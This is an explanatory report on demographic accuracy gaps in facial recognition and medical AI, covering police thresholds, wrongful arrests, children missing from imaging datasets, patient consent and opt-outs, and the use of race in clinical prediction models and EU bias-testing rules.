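The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, who had agreed to have their pictures used in such tests. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer was in the gallery, and without a threshold the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any match was a false alarm. The table shows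 how a threshold changed the results.

| Threshold | Right person found | False alarms: Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
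| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false alarms were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is imprecise because there were only about 800 searches for white women, so their rate of 0.1% represents about one false alarm. At 0.75 the ratio was 12, and at 0.70 it was 5. As in the invented example, a stricter threshold reduced false alarms for everyone but increased the ratio. The strictest threshold eliminated false alarms, but the software then missed 13% of the Black, 9% of the white and 2% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery.

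Real police searches are probably more error-prone than the test, because the police gallery is about 100 times as large and police often search with blurred or dark pictures.

A false alarm harms someone in the gallery who looks like the unknown person in the crime scene picture, and who is usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be harmed if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they accounted for about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, although they accounted for 69% of arrests. If the police searched equally often for every group, the shares would be 37% for Black women and 4% for white men. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's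 bias. The estimates assume a gallery with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.

Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article by the journalists Wilding and Boffey based on internal documents, describes how the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. These figures count possible matches whether or not they were correct, so they don't show how many real suspects the police lost.

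The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office has said that the software, at the setting police use, finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is on file. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a software vendor. That percentage also suggests the police had not returned to the higher threshold.

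Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version of its software and that later versions had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* reports that the laboratory found no differences between groups in the new algorithm's performance. The Home Office makes the weaker claim that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant differences.

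### Do the gaps come from missing training data?

The results for algorithms from China are the most suggestive evidence that training data matter. They fit a 2011 finding that Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. The obvious explanation is that developers train on the faces they can most easily collect, so each algorithm learns to distinguish the people around its developers. When NIST announced its 2019 results, Grother called them an encouraging sign that more diverse data could produce fairer results, "should it be possible for developers to use such data". Consent and privacy rules are one reason developers may not be able to use it.

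But NIST didn't see any of the training sets, and Grother stressed that the study had not explored causes. A developer's location is only a rough guide to whose faces are in its data, and companies in different countries may also use different methods. Accuracy gaps also remained when researchers balanced their training pictures by race. Their balanced set was still uneven in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists notes that faces in the set's Asian and Indian categories consistently appeared larger in the picture than the others.

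In the British results, the false alarm rate at the same threshold was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A general shortage of Black faces in the training data would not explain this difference. A shortage of Black women's faces in particular might, but nobody outside Cognitec can check.

Poor photographs often cause false non-matches. In American mugshots, which police take under standard lighting, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates, but in the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. NIST explains that a badly exposed picture loses detail in dark or very fair skin, and that a camera at the wrong height photographs tall and short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting could fix these errors without new training data. They would do less to reduce false matches, because demographic gaps in false match rates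 appear even in excellent photographs.

Developers can also reduce false matches without more faces. Grother and colleagues point out that a search algorithm can use the gallery to correct for differences between groups, and Idemia has publicly described how it achieved equal false alarm rates. Grother and colleagues also suggest raising thresholds and combining face recognition with iris scans.

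Missing data is therefore a plausible cause of some of the false match gaps, but how much it contributes is unknown. A group's pictures can also be scarce without anyone having excluded them for ethical reasons. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early dataset, was 77.5% male because it came from news photographs, and the news featured more men. To measure the effect of ethical exclusion, a company would have to train its commercial algorithm with and without the pictures that people had objected to, and submit both versions to NIST.

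### Wrongful arrests and Rite Aid

By March 2026, police in the United States had wrongly arrested people after false matches in at least nine documented cases. Most of the people arrested were Black. The table uses the Federation of American Scientists' descriptions of four of these cases to separate the software's errors from the decisions people made.

| Person arrested | The software's error | Human decisions |
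|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | A false match with a dim, blurred surveillance picture | Police asked an insurance company employee who had not seen the theft to pick him out, and did not check his alibi |
| Christopher Gatlin | A false match with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face | Police steered the victim towards identifying him, and he spent 17 months in jail |
| Porcha Woodruff | A false match with a carjacking suspect | Police held her for 11 hours although she was eight months pregnant and the suspect on video was not |
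| Trevis Williams | A false match with a suspect in New York | Police arrested him although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description |

In each case, the false match drew police attention to an innocent person, and a fairly basic check could have cleared them. The search that led to Gatlin used a picture too poor for anyone to expect a reliable result. In another investigation, a detective got no results from a bad surveillance image, decided that the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead, which better training data would not have prevented.

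Nine cases are too few to show how much the algorithms' racial gaps contributed. Black people could be over-represented among them because the software mistakes Black people for someone else more often, because police search for them more often, or because more of them are in the mugshot galleries. White people are also at risk. Police jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

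Human review is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pictures as the software and recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. Investigators may also trust the software too much. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), British inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers had relied on them too heavily in a few cases. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

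The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case, they searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

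Rite Aid's system produced more false matches in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, which is consistent with the gaps NIST measured. But Rite Aid had also chosen to install the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, filled its gallery with low-quality photos, never tested the system's accuracy and didn't tell staff that the alerts could be wrong. Even an algorithm with equal error rates would have led to more false accusations in the neighbourhoods where the company used it most.

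### Whether accuracy makes people safer

All of this assumes that people are safer when face recognition works well on them, which many critics dispute. Governments have used the technology to watch Uyghurs in China and to track Palestinians. On this view, a system that fails to recognise people in these groups gives them some protection, and adding their communities' faces to the training data would remove it.

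Accuracy also doesn't affect whom the police choose to scan. In 2025, South Wales officers photographed 271 people with a phone app that searches for their faces. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of those people but only about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). A perfectly accurate algorithm would not have changed that disparity. The campaign group Privacy International (2026) therefore argues that governments should first ask whether to use such technology at all, or whether something less intrusive would do.

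Better accuracy can increase the total number of mistakes. If a new system makes half as many errors per search, but police search three times as often because of its reputation, the total number of errors will rise by 50%.

The main reply is that organisations use inaccurate systems anyway. Rite Aid ran its system for eight years without testing it. British police chiefs knew their system was biased and still went back to the lower threshold. Where that happens, withholding a group's pictures does not protect its members from surveillance, and it may expose them to more false accusations. More accurate systems also help people who want to be found or identified. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

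Organisations sometimes stop using a system when they find evidence of errors. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police suspended live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. But such a suspension lasts only until the developer fixes the problem, so it does little to protect people who object to being recognised even when the system is accurate.

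The dispute is easier to settle for false matches than for false non-matches. Hardly anyone benefits when police falsely match an innocent person, so reducing false matches makes almost everyone safer. Reducing false non-matches helps whoever is searching, whatever their purpose. More training data will often reduce both kinds of error. Raising the match threshold makes both false and correct matches rarer, which gives some protection to innocent people and to those who fear being watched, without using anyone's picture for training. But it also makes police miss more of the people they have good reason to look for.

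Legal limits directly address the use of correct matches. Maryland allows police to use face recognition only for certain serious crimes, Montana and Utah require a warrant, and San Francisco and Boston have banned police use. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the UK government promised a law that would set out police powers and duties and create an independent body to enforce standards.

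## Medical studies of missing patients and missing race data

Anyone can count the patients in many of the scans used to train medical AI, because those scans are public, unlike the pictures used to train commercial face recognition. Researchers can also use hospital records to test what happens when they remove one fact about every patient, such as race, from the data a model uses.

### Children in public scans

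In an April 2026 *Nature Health* paper, Hua, Erdman and colleagues reviewed 203 public medical imaging datasets. According to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a third of the datasets lacked patient ages. The 135 datasets with usable ages contained 6,026 children among 512,608 patients, or 1.2%. Only five datasets consisted entirely of children.

Children make up about 22% of the US population but only about 4% of its imaging examinations, because doctors scan them less often than adults. If the datasets had matched that 4%, they would have contained about 20,500 children, more than three times as many as they did. This comparison is rough because the dataset figures are for patients from many countries, while the 4% is for examinations in seven American health systems in 2016.

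The shortage of children's images varies by type of scan. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026), from Erdman's hospital, estimates that for every image of a child, public datasets hold 6 adult images in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT. The children's images also come from very few sources. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review, found that for each type of scan, a single dataset supplied at least 70% of them. A blog post with the same title by Lu, Hua and Erdman reports that developers could find almost 19,000 MRI images for training models to diagnose diseases such as cancer, five of which came from children.

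### Adult models and children's hearts

The team also tested how models trained on adults perform on children, using a well-known difference in anatomy. Doctors can recognise an enlarged heart on an X-ray by comparing its width with the chest's. Children's hearts are naturally larger relative to their chests, so doctors accept a higher ratio in children than in adults.

Erdman and colleagues trained the same type of network separately on four datasets that consisted mainly of adult chest X-rays, from Vietnam, Spain and the United States. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the highest value of

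sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal hearts that it does not flag. The researchers then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged 10 or under from a hospital in Vietnam, so every flag was a false alarm.

All four models raised more false alarms for younger children. The correlation between age and the false alarm rate was −0.93, close to the −1 of a perfect straight line. The error rate reached 50% for children aged 0 to 1. Healthy adults showed no consistent pattern by age. Children's X-rays often have lower contrast, but correcting for that did not solve the problem.

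The children's X-rays came from a different hospital than the training images, which might raise errors for children of all ages. But the change of hospital can't easily explain why errors fell steadily with age among children at the same hospital. A bigger limitation is that nobody trained a comparison model on data that included children. Developers might prevent many of these false alarms by setting a higher threshold for infants, which would take far fewer children's scans than training a new model.

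Infants' chests look different from adults' chests, so the result fits the finding of Alloula and colleagues that excluding a group does the most damage when that group looks unlike everyone else. Their chest X-ray model did not need extra old patients in its training data, perhaps because old patients' chests resemble those of other adults.

Every child in the test was healthy, so it could not show how often the models miss disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* describes a 2026 review in which one system for detecting tuberculosis caught only 19% of cases in children. There is still little evidence of this kind. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, another review of such tests, covers 20 articles, some of which tested models on the same sets of children.

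### Devices labelled for children

Doctors may use a device on children even if its makers developed it for adults. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) examined approval documents for 876 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by March 2024. Of these, 149 had labels that allowed use in children. The makers of 28, or 19%, reported testing the algorithm on data that included children. Another 22 devices were tested only on adults, and the documents for the remaining 99 didn't make clear whether the test data included children.

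Brewster and colleagues looked only at validation data, which makers use to test an algorithm, so their study doesn't show whether a device in the 19% or one of the 99 was trained on children's data. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children* nevertheless describes the 19% as devices developed with children's data.

Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, counted more strictly. Of 952 devices, 42 had labels that specifically covered ages below 18, and five of those were only for children. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages", which probably explains most of the difference between 42 and 149.

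### Consent, privacy, rarity and cost

Some of the information is missing for privacy reasons. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for medical imaging, notes that hospitals don't always keep age, sex and ethnicity when they anonymise scans. Lu and colleagues suspect that some dataset creators withheld ages because an age can help someone identify a patient. Withholding ages leaves the children in the dataset, but developers can no longer check how well a model works on them.

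Privacy is a poor explanation in other cases. Erdman and colleagues found eight datasets that reused images from public sets that listed ages, and all eight left the ages out. Anyone could still look them up in the original sets, so omitting them gave patients little or no protection.

Consent rules probably keep some children out of the data. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* lists stricter consent requirements, privacy concerns and limited research funding among the reasons that hospitals don't collect or share more children's images. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* adds that consent requirements make it harder to pool children's scans from several hospitals. Neither review estimates how many scans are missing as a result.

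The count of 6,026 children also leaves out data that developers can get only with permission. In the 2025 version, this rule excluded most of the children's cancer datasets in the Cancer Imaging Archive, a large American collection. Developers can apply to use these scans, so the scans may still end up in training sets. Hospitals can also build large collections of their own. Zapotoczny and colleagues mention NeoCLIP, a project that assembled more than 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns, with doctors' notes, from 16 years of care.

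Other causes have little to do with consent. Florence Bourgeois, who worked on the device study with Brewster, says companies expect to earn less from products for children because children are a small and mostly healthy part of the population. She also mentions the cost and red tape of research on a vulnerable group, which is partly an ethical safeguard. Doctors avoid CT scans and X-rays in children to spare them radiation, not to restrict who may use the data. Cancer scans, which are more common in older adults, explain little of the gap in the datasets. When Erdman and colleagues left out all the cancer datasets, children's share rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

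Children make up 22% of Americans but only 4% of scans. Ethical exclusion can't explain that gap, which depends mainly on who needs a scan. It could explain part of the further drop to 1.2% in shared datasets, along with cost, weak demand and neglect. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, but hospitals could find out by recording why each child's scan did not reach a shared dataset.

### Who declines to share health records

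In *Demographic differences in willingness to share electronic health records*, Joseph, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied 25,852 adults who had joined All of Us, an American government programme that collects health data for research. Only 2.3% refused access to their health records. The odds of refusing were 1.74 times as high for women as for men, and 2.44 times as high for people educated beyond high school as for others. Younger people also refused more often, while race and ethnicity had no independent effect. Joseph and colleagues conclude that these refusals are unlikely to limit the value of the data.

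That conclusion applies to people who had already volunteered for a research programme, and people who distrust such programmes may never have joined. Refusal was also more common in All of Us as a whole. *Long-Term Engagement of Diverse Study Cohorts in Decentralized Research* reports that 94.6% of 329,078 participants agreed to share all their records, so about one in 19 did not.

How researchers ask for consent can matter far more than these differences between groups. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review of 15 studies, describes a South Australian trial by Berry and colleagues, who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records. They randomly sent 1,129 mothers one of two letters. One asked the mother to reply if she agreed, and 21% did. The other asked her to reply if she objected, and 95.6% of children stayed in the study.

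The smaller sample was also less representative. Mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers in the highest income bracket were twice as likely as those in the lowest. With the opt-out letter, the team found no significant differences by education or income. However, only 25 mothers refused, so the team could have detected only very large differences.

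Across the review's opt-in studies, 57% of people agreed when researchers wrote to them, and 86% agreed when somebody asked them aloud. Developers can therefore keep opt-in consent and lose far fewer patients by paying staff to ask, although patients may also find it harder to say no to a doctor than to a letter.

Losing a small share of patients can remove many of the sickest. The review includes a study of New Zealand's breast cancer register, which lacked consent from about 10% of 9,244 women with invasive cancer. Of the women without recorded consent, 13% had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who consented. By these figures, the register lost about a third of its patients with advanced disease. A model trained on the remaining women would have far fewer examples of such cancer and would underestimate how common it is, at 3% of patients instead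 of about 4%. Some of the missing women may never have received a consent form, so better procedures might have included them without overriding anyone's refusal.

### Opt-outs in England

Patients in England can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for anything beyond their own care. In May 2021, the government announced a central database of family doctors' records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.34 million people opted out in the month to the end of June, which raised the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. By January 2024, the share had risen to only 5.4%.

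At the end of June 2021, 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men had opted out. The rate was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.4%, and was only 1.4% for children under 10. It ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, but poorer areas did not have consistently higher or lower rates. The published figures did not include ethnicity. An analysis of 2017 data had suggested that Black people opted out more often than white and Asian people.

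Surveys suggest that many more people object than opt out. In a German survey, *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism*, 22.6% of people opposed sharing their electronic records for research and 43.4% were willing. A low opt-out rate may therefore reflect inertia as much as agreement, as Lawenda found with website owners who keep their platform's default settings. *Factors affecting willingness to share electronic health data among California consumers* found that Black respondents' odds of being willing to share were about a third of white respondents' odds, and Hispanic respondents' odds were less than half. *Giving something back*, a review of British and Irish research, found conflicting results on age, education and ethnicity.

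### How refusals could affect a model

None of these consent studies compared models trained with and without data from people who refused, so any effect on a medical AI system is an inference from who is missing. In England, even a well-funded team would struggle to measure that effect, because opting out removes the records needed for the comparison.

Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, 10% with anxiety and 1% with a rare cancer, and made the two conditions unrelated. If both conditions affected people's decisions to opt out, the remaining records could show a false link between them.

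The size of this distortion depends on the pattern of refusals. The odds ratio compares the odds of cancer in people with and without anxiety, so a value of 1 means there is no link. Suppose 5% of people with neither condition opt out, 10% of people with one condition, and 15% of people with both. The odds ratio in the remaining data is then

(0.85 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.997

which is harmless. If 30% of people with both conditions opt out, the ratio drops to 0.82, and anxiety seems to protect against cancer. A model trained on those records would underestimate the risk for anxious patients.

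England's current opt-out rate probably does little damage to models of common diseases. Tazare and colleagues cite evidence that a major research database, which leaves out people who have opted out, was broadly representative before opt-outs rose in June 2021. The risk is greater for rare diseases and small groups, especially if their members distrust the health service. Researchers with permission to use complete records could estimate this risk by deleting patients in the pattern seen in the Australian trial or the New Zealand register, then retraining a model and testing it on everyone.

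### Predicting cancer recurrence without race

Withholding a whole record is usually the patient's choice, but developers decide whether a medical model uses race. Many want to remove it because they fear racial profiling, and because race is a social category whose links with health largely reflect unequal treatment. A race term in an equation can make those links look biological. Some hospitals have removed race from their algorithms.

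In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested how removing race data affects predictions of whether bowel cancer will return. They used the records of 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in Southern California, who had surgery for bowel cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

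The team built four models from the same clinical facts, such as the stage of the cancer. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and allowed their effect to vary with the stage. The third allowed every clinical fact to have a different effect in each racial or ethnic group, and the fourth used a separate model for each group. The team divided the patients into five parts and predicted the risk in each part with a model trained on the other four parts.

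They counted anyone with a predicted risk above 5% as high risk. This threshold is low because missing a cancer recurrence is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of recurrences that the model missed, and the second is the share of patients without a recurrence whom it flagged as high risk.

| Model | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
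|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | 7.2% / 68.2% | 3.1% / 69.1% | 8.3% / 65.0% | 12.0% / 70.0% | 10.0% / 64.4% |
| With race | 7.3% / 69.9% | 7.9% / 64.1% | 7.0% / 74.9% | 9.2% / 75.7% | 1.6% / 81.9% |
| Every effect varies by group | 8.6% / 68.6% | 8.1% / 63.7% | 8.5% / 64.6% | 10.2% / 82.6% | 7.6% / 70.6% |
| Separate models | 8.5% / 68.7% | 8.4% / 61.6% | 8.3% / 69.0% | 8.3% / 85.7% | 9.5% / 70.6% |

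The model without race missed almost four times as large a share of recurrences in Hispanic patients as in white patients. Including race nearly closed that gap, but it mostly shifted errors from other groups to white patients. Judging by each group's recurrence rate, the model with race missed about 10 more recurrences among white patients and 9 or 10 fewer among everyone else. These numbers are small, and the 95% range for the share of Hispanic patients' recurrences missed by the model without race is 6.0% to 18.6%.

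Including race had a clearer effect on calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual ones. Khor and colleagues measured calibration with a slope that should equal 1. Without race, the slope was 1.00 for all patients combined but 1.51 for Black patients. The model tended to overestimate risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimate it for high-risk ones, and a developer who checked only the overall slope would have missed this. When the model included race, the slope for Black patients was 1.09.

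The two more complicated models did worse overall. They had to estimate many effects from a few hundred patients in each minority group. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a separate model for each group. In the third model, the slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was only 0.58.

It is less clear whether including race led to better decisions. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the credit for recurrences found. At a 5% threshold, one recurrence found counts as much as 19 false alarms. The results are percentages of the highest possible score.

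| Approach | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | 65.4% | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| With race | 64.6% | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Treat everyone as high risk | 59.8% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

By this measure, including race slightly helped Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander patients and slightly hurt white and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, closely monitoring everyone without using a model would have been better than using either model. Manski's rule that an informative attribute never makes decisions worse assumes accurate risk estimates, and estimates from 4,230 patients are not accurate enough to guarantee that the rule holds.

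Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may make predictions worse for minority patients. Their calibration results support this for Black patients. The evidence that omission leads to worse care is weaker, because the effect on care depends on which errors matter most and on the threshold.

### When race corrects for poor records

Race can also be useful because hospitals record other facts less reliably for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest white. A family history of bowel cancer normally signals a higher risk. Black participants reported one less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know, although they developed the disease at a slightly higher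 rate.

A reported family history raised the odds of bowel cancer within 10 years by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants. A model without race gives family history the same weight for everyone, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. It also treats a blank family history as equally reassuring in both groups, though a Black patient may not know about a relative's illness.

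Zink and colleagues compared a model without race with one that included race and let the effect of family history vary by race. Including race hardly changed how well the model ranked participants by risk. Among Black participants, the chance that it ranked someone who developed cancer above someone who didn't rose from 60.8% to 61.1%. But the model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants', and including race largely corrected this. It also raised the proportion of Black people in the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors offered screening to that half, removing race would mean fewer Black patients were offered it.

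Missing reports are probably not the whole explanation. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants had a family history, the same share as white participants reported, but only 5.9% reported it. The other 2.5% would slightly raise the average risk of the people with no reported history. If a true family history raised risk by 74%, a reported one would still raise it by about 71%, not zero. Some participants may have wrongly reported a relative's cancer, or other risks may have outweighed family history. Chance may also have played a part, since the 95% range for Black participants runs from a 28% decrease in the odds to a 29% increase.

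*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* found a similar pattern for advanced growths in the bowel. Family history was a useful predictor for white patients, but the selection procedure dropped it from the model for Black patients. In the model for everyone, race itself added nothing significant. Race may therefore be useful because it affects how other facts relate to risk, which a developer would miss by testing race only as a separate predictor.

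### Race in kidney function equations

The best-known example of removing race from medicine is in estimates of kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product mainly from muscle, to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because in the studies behind it, Black people's kidneys filtered more blood, on average, than those of other people with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

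Critics objected that the equation treated a social category as a biological fact and that a higher estimate could delay care. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size. The multiplier would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient would have to get sicker to qualify.

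In 2021, American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without using race. Its developers compared estimates from the old and new equations with direct measurements of how much blood the kidneys filtered. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by about 4 millilitres a minute. Deleting its race multiplier would have led to an underestimate of about 7. The new equation, which the developers had refitted without race, underestimated kidney function by about 4 for Black patients and overestimated it by about 4 for everyone else.

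The direction of an error matters as much as its size. An underestimate can bring a patient specialist care or a transplant sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a medicine or withhold it. An overestimate can delay that care or lead to too high a dose. Removing race therefore helped some Black patients who needed a transplant, but created a new risk for others who needed full doses of a drug.

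Khor and colleagues also cite studies in which omitting race led to greater underestimation for Black people than for white people. Omitting race also made racial differences in the risk of kidney failure and death look smaller, which could draw attention away from the inequalities that cause them.

### When another variable can replace race

For kidney function, also measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, solves much of the problem because it depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. The developers of the 2021 equation found that a version with both substances, and without race, was more accurate than the one with creatinine alone and had smaller differences between racial groups. Measuring cystatin C requires an extra blood test, which costs money and isn't available everywhere.

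A replacement for race works if it carries the information that made race useful. Cystatin C does this because race was a poor proxy for whatever makes creatinine levels differ between people with equally healthy kidneys. The replacements for race in the urinary infection calculator that Anderson and colleagues studied probably worked for the same reason.

A replacement for race is harder to find when nobody knows why race predicts the outcome. Zink and colleagues added education, household income and health insurance, but family history still predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants. More accurate family histories, perhaps from relatives' medical records, might help, but collecting those records would raise new questions about consent. In their study of cancer recurrence, Khor and colleagues didn't identify what caused the differences between groups. The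 missing information could be about access to treatment, which a hospital could record, or about several kinds of disadvantage that no single variable captures.

The replacement for race must also be equally reliable for every group. People who can't afford to see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so a model that uses medical history may underestimate how sick they are, even though medical history seems more objective than race.

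Developers can check a replacement for race by adding race back to the new model. If predictions then improve for any group, the new variable hasn't captured everything race did. This check needs patients' race in the test data, even if the finished model never uses it.

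## When the excluded data are needed for safety testing

Testers of some non-clinical systems also need data that the finished model never uses. Suppose an auditor tests two systems on the same 10,000 people.

| Group | People tested | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,600 | 240 (2.5%) | 200 (2.1%) |
| Minority | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 50 (12.5%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 250 (2.5%) | 250 (2.5%) |

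System B makes five times as many errors on the minority as system A. Without labels showing who belongs to which group, the auditor sees only the last row and can't tell the systems apart.

A test like this needs much less data than training does. With 400 people from the minority, the 95% range for system B's error rate is about 9% to 16%. With 40 people and five errors, it would be about 4% to 27%, too wide to show how serious the problem is. A few hundred people from each group are enough to find a large gap in a common kind of error. Rare errors, such as false matches in face recognition, require far more people.

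### Training and testing as separate uses

The EU's AI Act defines training data and testing data separately. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", such as a model's weights. Testing data are used to check independently, before the system goes on sale, that it performs as expected.

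A person could reasonably consent to her photograph being used to test a model but not to train one. Testing doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't memorise the photograph and reproduce it later. If she changes her mind, she can also have it deleted from a test set, but not from a trained model.

In practice, training and testing can overlap. The Act has a third category, validation data, for tuning settings that the model doesn't learn by itself. But test data also shape the finished system when a developer uses test photographs to choose a match threshold, or tries 50 versions on the same people and keeps the best.

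### Why companies lack the labels

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) is based on interviews with 38 people who tried to detect bias in their companies' products or knew the policies and laws on demographic data. Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and check for discrimination. American mortgage lenders, for example, must record applicants' race, but most other consumer lenders are generally not allowed to ask about it.

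Besides the legal difficulties, the interviews raised questions about how to weigh privacy against fairness, how to define social categories, what counts as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should guess a customer's race at all.

Lenders have some of the longest experience with this kind of testing. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners and interviewed 35 people connected with American financial services, including engineers and lawyers. To keep participants from being identified, they left out demographic details and described jobs and employers only in general terms. As a result, readers can't check whether people from different groups saw the testing differently.

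Both teams recruited partly through their own professional networks and looked for people with relevant experience. Their interviews are good evidence of the kinds of obstacles practitioners face, but not of how common each one is. Companies that never look for bias are probably missing from both studies.

### The European exception for bias testing

Under European data protection law, developers need a specific exception to use racial data for testing as well as training. Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to provide one, which let developers of high-risk systems, the ones the Act regulates most strictly, use such data to detect and correct bias.

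*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, effective 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of all other AI systems and models. Lawmakers reasoned that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also do harm, such as a scoring tool that keeps some groups from getting public permits.

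The European Commission had also wanted to relax the test for using the data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Parliament and the member states kept the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

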